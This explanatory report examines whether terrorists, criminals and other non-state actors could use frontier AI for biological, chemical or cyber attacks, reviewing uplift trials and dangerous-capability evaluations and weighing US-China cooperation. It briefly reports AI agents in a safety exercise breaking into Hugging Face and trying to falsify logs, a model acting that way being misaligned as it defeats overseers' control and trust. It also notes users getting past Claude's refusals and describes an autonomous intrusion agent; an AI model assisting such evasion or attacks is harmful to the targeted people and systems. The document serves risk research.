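# Non-state actors, dangerous AI capabilities and the security case for international cooperation

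## What is the argument for cooperating against non-state actors?

Although the United States and China compete hard over artificial intelligence (AI), officials and scholars in both countries have argued that the two should cooperate to keep terrorists, criminals and lone individuals from using powerful AI systems to do great harm. On 14 May 2026, during a summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted by Semafor. By "these models" he meant the most powerful ones. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic, had just exposed major weaknesses in software, and that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt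 the financial system.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, gives a fuller version of the argument behind Bessent's remark in *AI risks from non-state actors*. He wrote it for a series of unofficial talks on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Two Chinese participants, Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng, published replies that accept most of his case but question whether cooperation between two countries is enough.

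### Who the actors are

UN Security Council *Resolution 1540* (2004), which obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands, defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The Council limited the definition to that resolution, but it suits the AI argument well enough because it depends on the actor's authority, not its motive. The resolution also doesn't rely on any definition of "terrorist", as Datan (2005) pointed out in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, so governments that disagree about who is a terrorist can still apply it.

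Without the resolution's limits, the term "non-state actor" would literally also cover Anthropic, a university laboratory or a hobbyist with a laptop. The argument for cooperation concerns only those who intend harm, and they differ greatly in money, skill and aims.

Lone individuals usually have the least of the first two, and their aims range from a private grudge to mass murder. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes the case of Grégoire Moutaux, a French far-right extremist who planned 15 attacks around the 2016 European football championship. His plan failed because he needed another person to supply the weapons. He offered a Ukrainian serviceman €16,000 for rifles, grenade launchers, detonators and 125 kilograms of TNT. The serviceman told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale go ahead under its control and then arrested Moutaux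 at the Polish border.

A terrorist group can divide the work among its members, and it pursues a political or religious cause that may also restrain it. Kempkey and colleagues note that groups relying on a local population for recruits, money and legitimacy risk losing all three if they kill indiscriminately. An apocalyptic sect doesn't have this reason for restraint.

Criminal groups want profit, and mass killing rarely helps them make it. But a gang that locks a hospital's computers for ransom may kill people unintentionally. Criminal groups can often pay for skills they lack, and they learn fast. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico, for example, rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite.

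State proxies complicate the argument, because the state behind the threat may be one of the governments whose cooperation the argument calls for. A state proxy is a group that a state funds, directs or tolerates and whose acts the state can deny. The state may supply far more money, weapons and training than the group could get on its own, and the group's aims are partly the state's. Iran, for example, spent four decades building its network of allied armed groups. Proxies still fall under the Security Council's definition of a non-state actor, because a government that denies directing a group can hardly claim to have given it lawful authority.

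### What they might get hold of

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by Chinese and British researchers, defines the frontier by what systems can do and sets no threshold for size or computing power. Because the frontier moves as models improve, a model that counted as frontier two years ago may now be ordinary and cheap, though it can still do everything it could then.

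Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and these models are called open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access over the internet, which lets them apply safeguards: training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, filters that block those requests, and monitoring that identifies suspicious users.

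The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) says that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few criminals or terrorists could pay that, so the worry is that they will use, copy or steal a model somebody else has built.

The remaining term, uplift, means how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the other tools they already have. A chatbot that repeats a library book gives no uplift to someone who has the book. An uplift study measures this by comparing people who have the model with similar people who have, say, only internet search. Uplift depends on the skills and tools people start with, so the same model can help an amateur a lot and a proxy with professional trainers hardly at all. The reverse can happen if the model is useful only to someone who already knows what to ask.

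### The five premises

Put in order, the argument has five premises.

1. **AI can give small groups destructive abilities.** Chan thinks that abilities once limited to sophisticated militaries may now be within reach of small groups without expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more guarded. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. Failing to exclude a danger is weaker than demonstrating one, and the report's contributors add that it remains hard to judge how far the difficulty of getting materials still holds such people back.

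2. **Small groups can obtain the AI that does this.** Chan observes that anyone with several hundred dollars can use a frontier model. But a customer whose dangerous questions the safeguards reliably block has bought the model without the dangerous capability. Kempkey and colleagues treat access as an assumption: if powerful AI reaches non-state actors later or less widely than they suppose, the effects they describe arrive later or come out weaker.

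3. **No state can prevent this alone.** If one country imposes strict safeguards, attackers can turn to a laxer country's models. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage", and Zheng writes of "security arbitrage" in much the same sense. The reasoning does not stop conveniently at two countries, though. American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the top models, which is why Chan starts with those two governments, while Zheng considers their cooperation necessary and far from sufficient.

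4. **Rival states would both lose.** Both countries have power grids, banks and hospitals that a capable attacker could damage, and an engineered disease would not respect a border. The premise is weaker for an attack that would fall on one side only, and weaker still where the attacker is the other side's proxy.

5. **There are joint measures that cost each state less than they save it.** Chan proposes common guidelines for what models may help with, shared information about people who have tried to misuse them, and emergency lines between governments. The objections are about price and about whether anyone could check compliance. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic US senator, told Semafor that talks with China would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Michael O'Hanlon, Chan's colleague at Brookings, points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive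 sites that make traditional arms control easier to verify.

Any one of these five premises can fail while the others hold, and the best policy depends on which one fails. If AI adds little to what small groups could already do, governments can rely on ordinary policing. If developers can keep the dangerous capabilities secure, each state should concentrate on protecting its own laboratories. If a state can deal with the threat alone, it does not need its rival's help. If only one side would suffer the losses, it should work with its allies, who would share them. If the drawbacks of every joint measure outweigh its benefits, governments are left with defence at home, which means patching software, improving hospitals and getting sellers of dangerous materials to be more careful.

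The argument also needs all five premises to be true together. If, purely for illustration, each has an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. Finding every premise plausible is therefore not enough to make the conclusion likely. The argument may still justify action, since a government may well pay for a cheap precaution at odds of one in three. In practice, the premises are also matters of degree, and they may hold for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons, or the reverse.

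### Attempts, success and severity

The word "harm" in the argument covers several quantities. Kempkey and colleagues use a standard formula from risk assessment to separate them:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × severity

Attempts are the number of times someone tries a catastrophic attack in a given period, the chance of success is the share of attempts that work, and severity is the damage a successful attack does. In a hypothetical case with 20 attempts a decade, a 1% chance of success and 1,000 deaths per successful attack, the expected toll is 20 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 200 deaths a decade. If AI doubles both the attempts and the chance of success, the expected toll rises fourfold to 40 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 800, even though severity is unchanged. The increase due to AI is 600 deaths a decade.

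There is little reason to expect AI to change all three factors together. A human mentor can help plan an attack by answering questions and adapting instructions to the materials at hand, which a bomb-making manual cannot do. But every conversation with a mentor gives an informer a chance to listen in. AI offers the same flexibility to someone working alone, which could draw in people who would otherwise never have tried and improve the plans of those already determined. Severity is harder to change, because advice does not supply explosives or get them past a guard. Moutaux, for example, would still have needed to obtain TNT. Kempkey and colleagues observe that decades of freely available manuals produced no surge in sophisticated attacks.

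They compare planning with two other routes: skills that fighters and criminals bring back from war zones, and AI that helps separate groups find one another and coordinate. The table shows how likely they think each factor is to increase as AI advances.

| Route | Attempts | Chance of success | Severity | Confidence in the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
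| AI-assisted planning | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-enabled coordination | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

A rating of "highly likely" means that the factor will very probably rise. The researchers do not estimate by how much, so the doublings in the invented example are not a forecast. For the near term, their ratings are mostly lower, and for planning they rate a rise in severity as unlikely.

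The factors can also move in opposite directions. Suppose AI brings in 20 less skilled attackers who succeed 0.25% of the time, while the original 20 still succeed 1% of the time. Attempts double, but the expected toll rises only from 200 deaths to 250, because the average success rate falls. Defenders use AI too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether they or the attackers will gain more from it in cybersecurity. Severity may be easier to raise in a cyberattack than in a bombing, because a program needs no explosives and the same code can strike many targets at once.

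Because the formula uses average severity, it does not show how deaths are distributed across attacks. An average of 1,000 deaths could describe a hundred successful attacks that each kill 1,000 people, or ninety-nine that each kill 10 and one that kills about 99,000. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but a government might reasonably spend far more to prevent the second. Much of the concern about biological weapons is about rare attacks that kill very many people.

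### Two other arguments for cooperation

Rival governments have at least two further reasons to talk about AI, and both are easy to confuse with this one.

The first is fear of war between states. AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, or spread false information during it. This danger comes from the governments themselves, and reducing it requires each to accept some restraint on its own conduct. Action against non-state actors requires less of them. In Zheng's account, the aim is to keep third parties away from the most dangerous capabilities while leaving both countries' AI development alone. This helps explain why the subject appeals to governments that agree on little else.

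Losing control of AI systems is a separate concern, because it requires no malicious person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and tried to falsify the logs. To the victim, this looks much like a criminal intrusion, but the remedies differ because catching criminals does not fix a system that misbehaves in its developer's own tests.

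Official talks have mixed these concerns. When the two governments agreed on a formal dialogue in September 2026, Bessent named uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as possible topics, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. One measure can address several concerns. Chan imagines a non-state attacker who disguises an attack on one country as the work of another, in which case an emergency line set up to deal with terrorism would also help prevent a war. It is much harder to apply evidence about one concern to another. When agents break out of a test, we learn something about control but very little about whether a small group with a chatbot could make a pathogen.

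## Does AI make biological and chemical attacks easier for small groups?

The fullest record of the obstacles to such attacks dates from the 1990s. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader decided to hasten the apocalypse he had predicted, tried to make both biological and chemical weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological programme as the most extensive known outside a state. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological work had done doctoral studies in virology. Members sprayed tonnes of biological material around Tokyo but apparently made nobody ill.

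### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

Much of the detail in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) comes from interviews with senior members of the group, some of them on death row.

The sect avoided ordering microbes from legitimate collections, presumably because the police could have traced the order, and Bleek thinks it most likely never had a strain that could hurt anyone. Even with a dangerous strain, it would probably have struggled to grow it. The head of the programme had studied viruses, not bacteria, and he lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. The production equipment was crude and home-made. Danzig and colleagues estimate that the sect brewed about 450 tonnes of one supposedly poisonous liquid. A member reportedly fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness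 afterwards. Delivery also went badly, and Bleek doubts that the sect's sprayers would have sickened many people even with an effective agent.

The chemical programme did kill people. On 20 March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the interview project, explained the difference in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", he said, whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can follow a recipe. Chemical weapons are therefore easier to make, but they do not multiply or pass from person to person, so the toll depends on how much the attackers can produce and release.

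Analysts disagree about how reassuring the sect's failure is. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concluded that biological terrorism may be far harder than many people had claimed, since a group with money, staff and motivation had failed at it. Bleek agrees that it is harder than people often suggest, but he blames the failure about as much on Aum's bungling as on the inherent difficulty. For instance, Aum tested its supposedly poisonous liquid on mice, saw no toxic effects and sprayed it anyway. A more careful group might have tried to find out what was wrong first.

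A chatbot can provide competent advice, such as a warning to take the failed test seriously, but it could not have supplied Aum with a dangerous strain.

The obstacles also come one after another, so the effect of AI help is hard to guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group must get past four obstacles and has a 50% chance at each. Its chance of getting past all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If AI removes one obstacle, the overall chance doubles to 12.5%. If AI raises the chance at every obstacle from 50% to 75%, the overall chance rises about fivefold, to 32%. But if one obstacle is nearly impassable, the overall chance stays close to zero however much AI helps with the other three. We therefore cannot tell much about AI's overall effect from evidence that it helps with one obstacle unless we also assess the others.

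### Tests on a screen

Researchers have measured AI's contribution with knowledge tests, planning exercises and laboratory trials. Knowledge tests are the cheapest, and models do very well on them.

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Massachusetts, introduced in 2025. It has 322 questions about diagnosing and fixing problems in experiments, knowledge that textbooks tend to leave out. About three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on portions of the test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models, working alone, scored between 55% and 61%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, did better than 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialities.

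A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that a person with no training can get it out. Hindustan Times also reports that biology novices who took the virology test with a model's help scored 28%. That is higher than the experts' score, but only about half of what the latest models scored on their own. Some of the gap may come from differences between the models, but a novice can also ask the wrong question or replace a correct answer with a bad guess.

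The figure for novices comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which tested people on eight sets of biology tasks that need only a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate overall as novices with only the internet. The samples were small. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written tasks, and 47 people with scientific or technical training did the programming tasks, most of them only one each. Still, a fourfold difference is large, and unlike a benchmark score, it measures how people perform when using a model.

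Planning exercises come a little closer to an attack, because participants have to produce a plan that someone then grades. In 2024 the think tank RAND published the results of a red-team exercise, in which participants play the attackers. Some teams planned a biological attack with a language model and others without one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the viability of their plans did not differ by a statistically significant amount, meaning that chance could easily explain any difference. OpenAI tested 100 people on a similar question with its GPT-4 model and found at most a mild improvement over internet access, which was also not statistically significant. Both studies tested models far less capable than today's, so their results are not evidence that current models are harmless.

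More recent results suggest that AI does help non-experts with planning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether non-experts could write protocols for recreating a virus from scratch. Those with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible one as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI checked feasibility in a real laboratory, which is a stricter test than asking graders whether a protocol looks right.

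The only known human trial with a 2026 model is also a planning exercise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer Reflection asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. Some used its model Beam, and others used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Graders checked each plan for 14 features it would need to work in practice. The Beam group produced fewer plans that scored above zero, and its best plan scored lower than the Kimi group's best.

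The study had few participants and compared one AI model with another. This comparison helps Reflection judge whether releasing Beam would make matters worse. It does not show how much either model adds to an internet search, so both could give a great deal of uplift even if the result for Beam is reassuring.

### The laboratory trial

A plan doesn't show whether the person who has it could carry it out. To test this, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with very little laboratory experience work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety filters were off, so refusals should have hindered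 the first group less than they would ordinary customers.

Participants worked on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a well-equipped laboratory, but no protocols and no teaching beyond safety and a four-hour introduction to using AI. Participants had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

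The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The models gave no detectable help on this measure.

The rest of the data is more favorable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without them, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When the researchers split the work into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on every step except completing the DNA task.

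Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that holds the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data fit anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. The researchers put the probability of a positive effect at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance.

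The trial's main weakness is the low completion rate. The planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. With the actual rates, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled a novice's odds of finishing. The completion rates of 5.2% and 6.6% are therefore not proof that AI doesn't help.

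The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants did not have to buy equipment, obtain restricted materials or avoid the police, and they did the steps as separate exercises rather than as a single project. But the trial may also understate what a determined person could do. Participants worked office hours with a fixed end date, and 40% of those with AI models never uploaded an image, although photographs are an obvious way to show a model what is happening at the bench. Those who did upload images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so this may matter less than it seems. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

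The trial's models are also dated. Most participants used o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's seventh week. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, or what happens once someone connects a model to laboratory robots or specialised biology tools.

No one appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models by late November 2026. Reflection is running wet-lab trials (with real samples and equipment) but describes them as at an early stage. AISI's internal studies, quoted by Transformer, found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. This suggests that chatbots can be useful in the lab, but measuring uplift requires knowing how many people would have succeeded without one. In the 2025 trial, more than half of the internet-only group learned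 to grow cells.

### What developers conclude about their own models

Developers release new models every few months, so they cannot wait for trials like these. They publish their own judgement of a model's risks in an accompanying document called a system card.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks, a model has "High" biological and chemical capability if it could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI first applied the label in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent. It said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice to that extent. OpenAI can therefore apply the label, and the stronger safeguards that come with it, without having found that an amateur has made, or could make, a weapon using the model.

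Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Separate thresholds make sense in terms of expected harm, because help with known weapons mostly increases the number of people who could succeed, while help with novel ones could make the worst attack more severe. A "well-resourced" actor sounds more like a state proxy, or a sect as rich as Aum, than a lone amateur. The finding therefore supports part of the argument about non-state actors but leaves open the most frightening question, whether AI could give significant help to an individual acting alone.

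The tests behind such judgements are changing as models outgrow the old ones. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out three from OpenAI's latest card:

- In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- Another asks it to invent new computational methods for biology.
- For the third, an outside company, Sequitur Research, had the model modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

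These tests measure whether AI can do a research scientist's work more than whether it can teach beginners. That makes them relevant to concerns about novel weapons, but they don't add to Hong and colleagues' work on the question about novices.

This is largely self-assessment. The company that wants to sell the model chooses most of the tests, sets the pass mark and decides what an ambiguous result means. The bias may not always be towards leniency, since a developer may also want to seem careful, or to seem to have built something powerful. Outside funding doesn't fully solve the problem, because some of it comes from the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of two funders with a seat on the advisory board of Hong and colleagues' trial, though the funders had no authority over the design. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up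 to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

Developers also rely heavily on screen-based tests in these decisions. Hindustan Times reports that results such as those from the virology test influenced them when they tightened their safeguards. Acting on such results is a defensible precaution, because waiting for laboratory proof would take a year or more per model. But it makes the safeguards poor evidence of how large the danger is.

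### Is laboratory skill still the barrier?

Sceptics and worriers largely agree on the results so far. They disagree about what defeated the novices, and whether AI can supply it.

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, sees laboratory work as the barrier. He told Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as introducing genetic material into cells and hoping. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* reports that Brendan Walker-Munro, a security researcher at Southern Cross University in Australia, also distinguishes having a method from being able to carry it out. The article adds that the equipment and materials cost tens of thousands of dollars. The experience of Hong and colleagues' participants fits this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show physical technique. Participants with access to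 models also trusted them less in the eighth week than in the second.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the phrase lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. The table gives their estimates of how long each skill takes to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
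| Running a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local equipment or scale | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, which many people already have. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students, some still at school, compete each year in engineering organisms.

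These numbers are weaker evidence than Jia and colleagues suggest. Students usually learn from someone in the room with them, and a secretive attacker lacks that help. And if basic skills were enough to build a virus, more than nine of the 153 people should have succeeded after eight weeks in a good laboratory. The trial does support Jia and colleagues on one point, though. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet-only group managed it.

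The best evidence on the dispute comes from a reanalysis of the same trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. Before touching any equipment, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. This is desk work, which should suit a language model.

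Of the 77 people with AI models, 60 requested materials and 12 completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested wrong ones too. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. The success rate was 41% among those 29, compared with 21% among the 56. Much of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill was the result of following bad advice.

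The 41% success rate at the bench may overstate how well novices in general would do, because the people who chose the right pieces may have been more capable already. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether those who chose wrongly would have failed anyway. The figure also covers only the group with models, so it doesn't measure uplift. It does, however, change what to expect of newer models, which should help more if wrong advice was a large part of the problem, but not if the only problem was poor manual skill. The researchers report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly worded questions.

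Besides coaching people, AI could operate specialist tools for them. Biological design tools, AI models that specialists use to design proteins or genetic sequences, have so far required some expertise to run. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents can manage the first steps of using such tools, which could make them accessible to people without that expertise. These steps are still some way from a finished design, and the researchers recommend testing separately whether agents can produce one.

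Automation could also remove some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, includes a demonstration in which an OpenAI model wrote and ran a protocol that joined pieces of DNA on a laboratory robot. This shows that some laboratory work no longer requires manual skill, but one success with one routine step, on a robot that somebody else had bought and installed, falls short of an automated weapons laboratory. On the digital tasks in the set, leading models already match or exceed human experts.

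Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological weapons at King's College London, thinks the more immediate danger comes from people who already have some expertise. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, citing The Guardian, reports her view that AI amplifies existing expertise but does not remove the need for it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes a similar point about people with some university training in biology, who can ask sharper questions than a novice and judge the answers.

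The few known cases fit her view better than they fit the picture of the amateur. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that researchers outside the United States had tried to use its Claude models for five pieces of potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some got around the model's restrictions after it blocked their first requests. Digi24 notes that legitimate laboratories run similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the cases do not show that anyone wanted a weapon. In India, police investigated a doctor and several others who allegedly used chatbots to look for information about making the poison ricin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them.

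If AI amplifies existing expertise, the number of dangerous people depends on how many experts want to kill. David Manheim, who heads a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer (*How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*) that most people have no wish to commit terrorism, and the few who do rarely have the biological skill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will end this separation of motive and skill by giving "intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Chan goes further and writes as if AI could already bring unskilled groups up to expert level. The laboratory evidence does not support a claim that strong, at least for the models of 2025.

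### The gap on chemical weapons

Almost all of this research is about biology. There is much less evidence on chemical weapons, even though non-state actors have killed far more people with them than with biological weapons. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* groups the two fields together when it reports that models have far surpassed people with doctorates on some specialist questions.

MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) recounts a much-cited experiment that turned an AI system for drug discovery towards harm and generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The danger is smaller than this number suggests, because Aum did not need a new molecule, sarin having been known for decades, and a group with an AI-designed molecule would still have to produce it. The same article notes that quite a few scientists consider existing precautions against AI-designed weapons adequate.

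If Danzig is right that chemistry is closer to following a recipe, though, a chatbot's written advice might remove more of the difficulty than it does in biology. Attackers would still have to obtain ingredients, produce the weapon and deliver it, and a given quantity could still harm only a limited number of people. No published trial has measured the effect on novices, so this is a guess.

### Evidence that would settle more of it

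The most useful next step would be to repeat the 2025 trial with current models and many more people. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a standard calculation shows that the trial would need roughly 300 participants in each group, rather than the original 75 or so, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. Allowing more time for the core tasks would also help, because more participants would finish.

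Such a trial could give fairly clear evidence of which side is right. If 2026 models gave correct advice at the desk but the share of novices who finish stayed near 5%, Imperiale's side would have the stronger argument, because only the bench work could explain the failures. If the share rose towards the 40% that the first trial's planners had assumed, it would be hard to keep treating inexperience as protection. A third group with a human tutor would show how much of the skill anyone can teach in the time available, which neither side knows now.

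GovAI says studies should include experts as well as novices, and calls for new designs to measure how much AI helps experts. It also recommends running laboratory trials about every six months, so that results are still current when published. It says the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such trials, more than a lack of money.

Researchers can't ethically test some of the obstacles that defeated Aum. They can't let volunteers practise spreading a pathogen over a city, and few would ask volunteers to try to get a dangerous order past the companies that make DNA. Chan suggests that AI could ease delivery, which would otherwise be a key bottleneck, but no published experiment shows whether it can.

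Even a dramatic laboratory result would not necessarily mean an equally large increase in real-world risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that a panel of forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

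## How does AI change cyberattacks and terrorist attacks by non-state actors?

AI can take over much more of a cyberattack than of a bombing or a biological attack, because cyberattackers work entirely at a computer, where an AI agent can work too. They also need none of the restricted materials that held Aum Shinrikyo back. There is more evidence about AI's role in cyberattacks than in terrorism. Researchers have measured models' hacking ability many times, and the number of victims is growing. For terrorism, there are a few well-documented plots and much conjecture.

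### The stages of a cyberattack

Attackers usually start with reconnaissance, finding out what systems the target runs and which are reachable from the internet. Then they need a way in, such as a flaw in the software, a stolen password or an employee who believes a fake message. The first machine they control is rarely the one they want, so they gain wider permissions and move through the network until they reach something valuable. There they copy data, lock it or shut systems down. A criminal also has to turn the attack into money without getting caught.

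Hackers have long had programs that automate single steps, such as scanning a network for known flaws, but a person had to read the results and decide what to try next. AI agents can now make those decisions. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* describes ARTEX, an open-source program that a developer published in summer 2026 for organisations testing their own security. An operator enters a target and an objective. The program breaks the objective into smaller tasks and gives them to several agents, which run existing security tools and choose their next step based on what they find. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to whichever one the operator chooses.

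Criminals and spies adopted Artex within weeks. The FBI warned on 13 November that the program could automate an intrusion from reconnaissance to data theft (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access, meaning powers normally reserved for administrators, in under three hours. People still choose the victims and, if the attack is for profit, collect the money.

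### Tests on simulated networks

AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is an early version of the model that worried finance officials before the Beijing summit. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded at expert-level challenges 73% of the time. No model could complete any of these challenges before April 2025.

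Each challenge tests a single skill, whereas a real attack strings dozens of steps together. AISI therefore built a cyber range, a mock network for practising attacks, and called it The Last Ones. Taking over this imaginary company takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would occupy a human for 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Within weeks a newer version managed 6 of 10. It also became the first to complete Cooling Tower, a range that includes the kind of equipment that runs industrial machinery, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

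The table also includes results from December 2026 on a much harder range, Zero Energy.

| Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None (average of 16 of 32 steps) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
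| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every run it completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the increase from three successes to six could be luck. The fact that no earlier model had finished is better evidence of progress.

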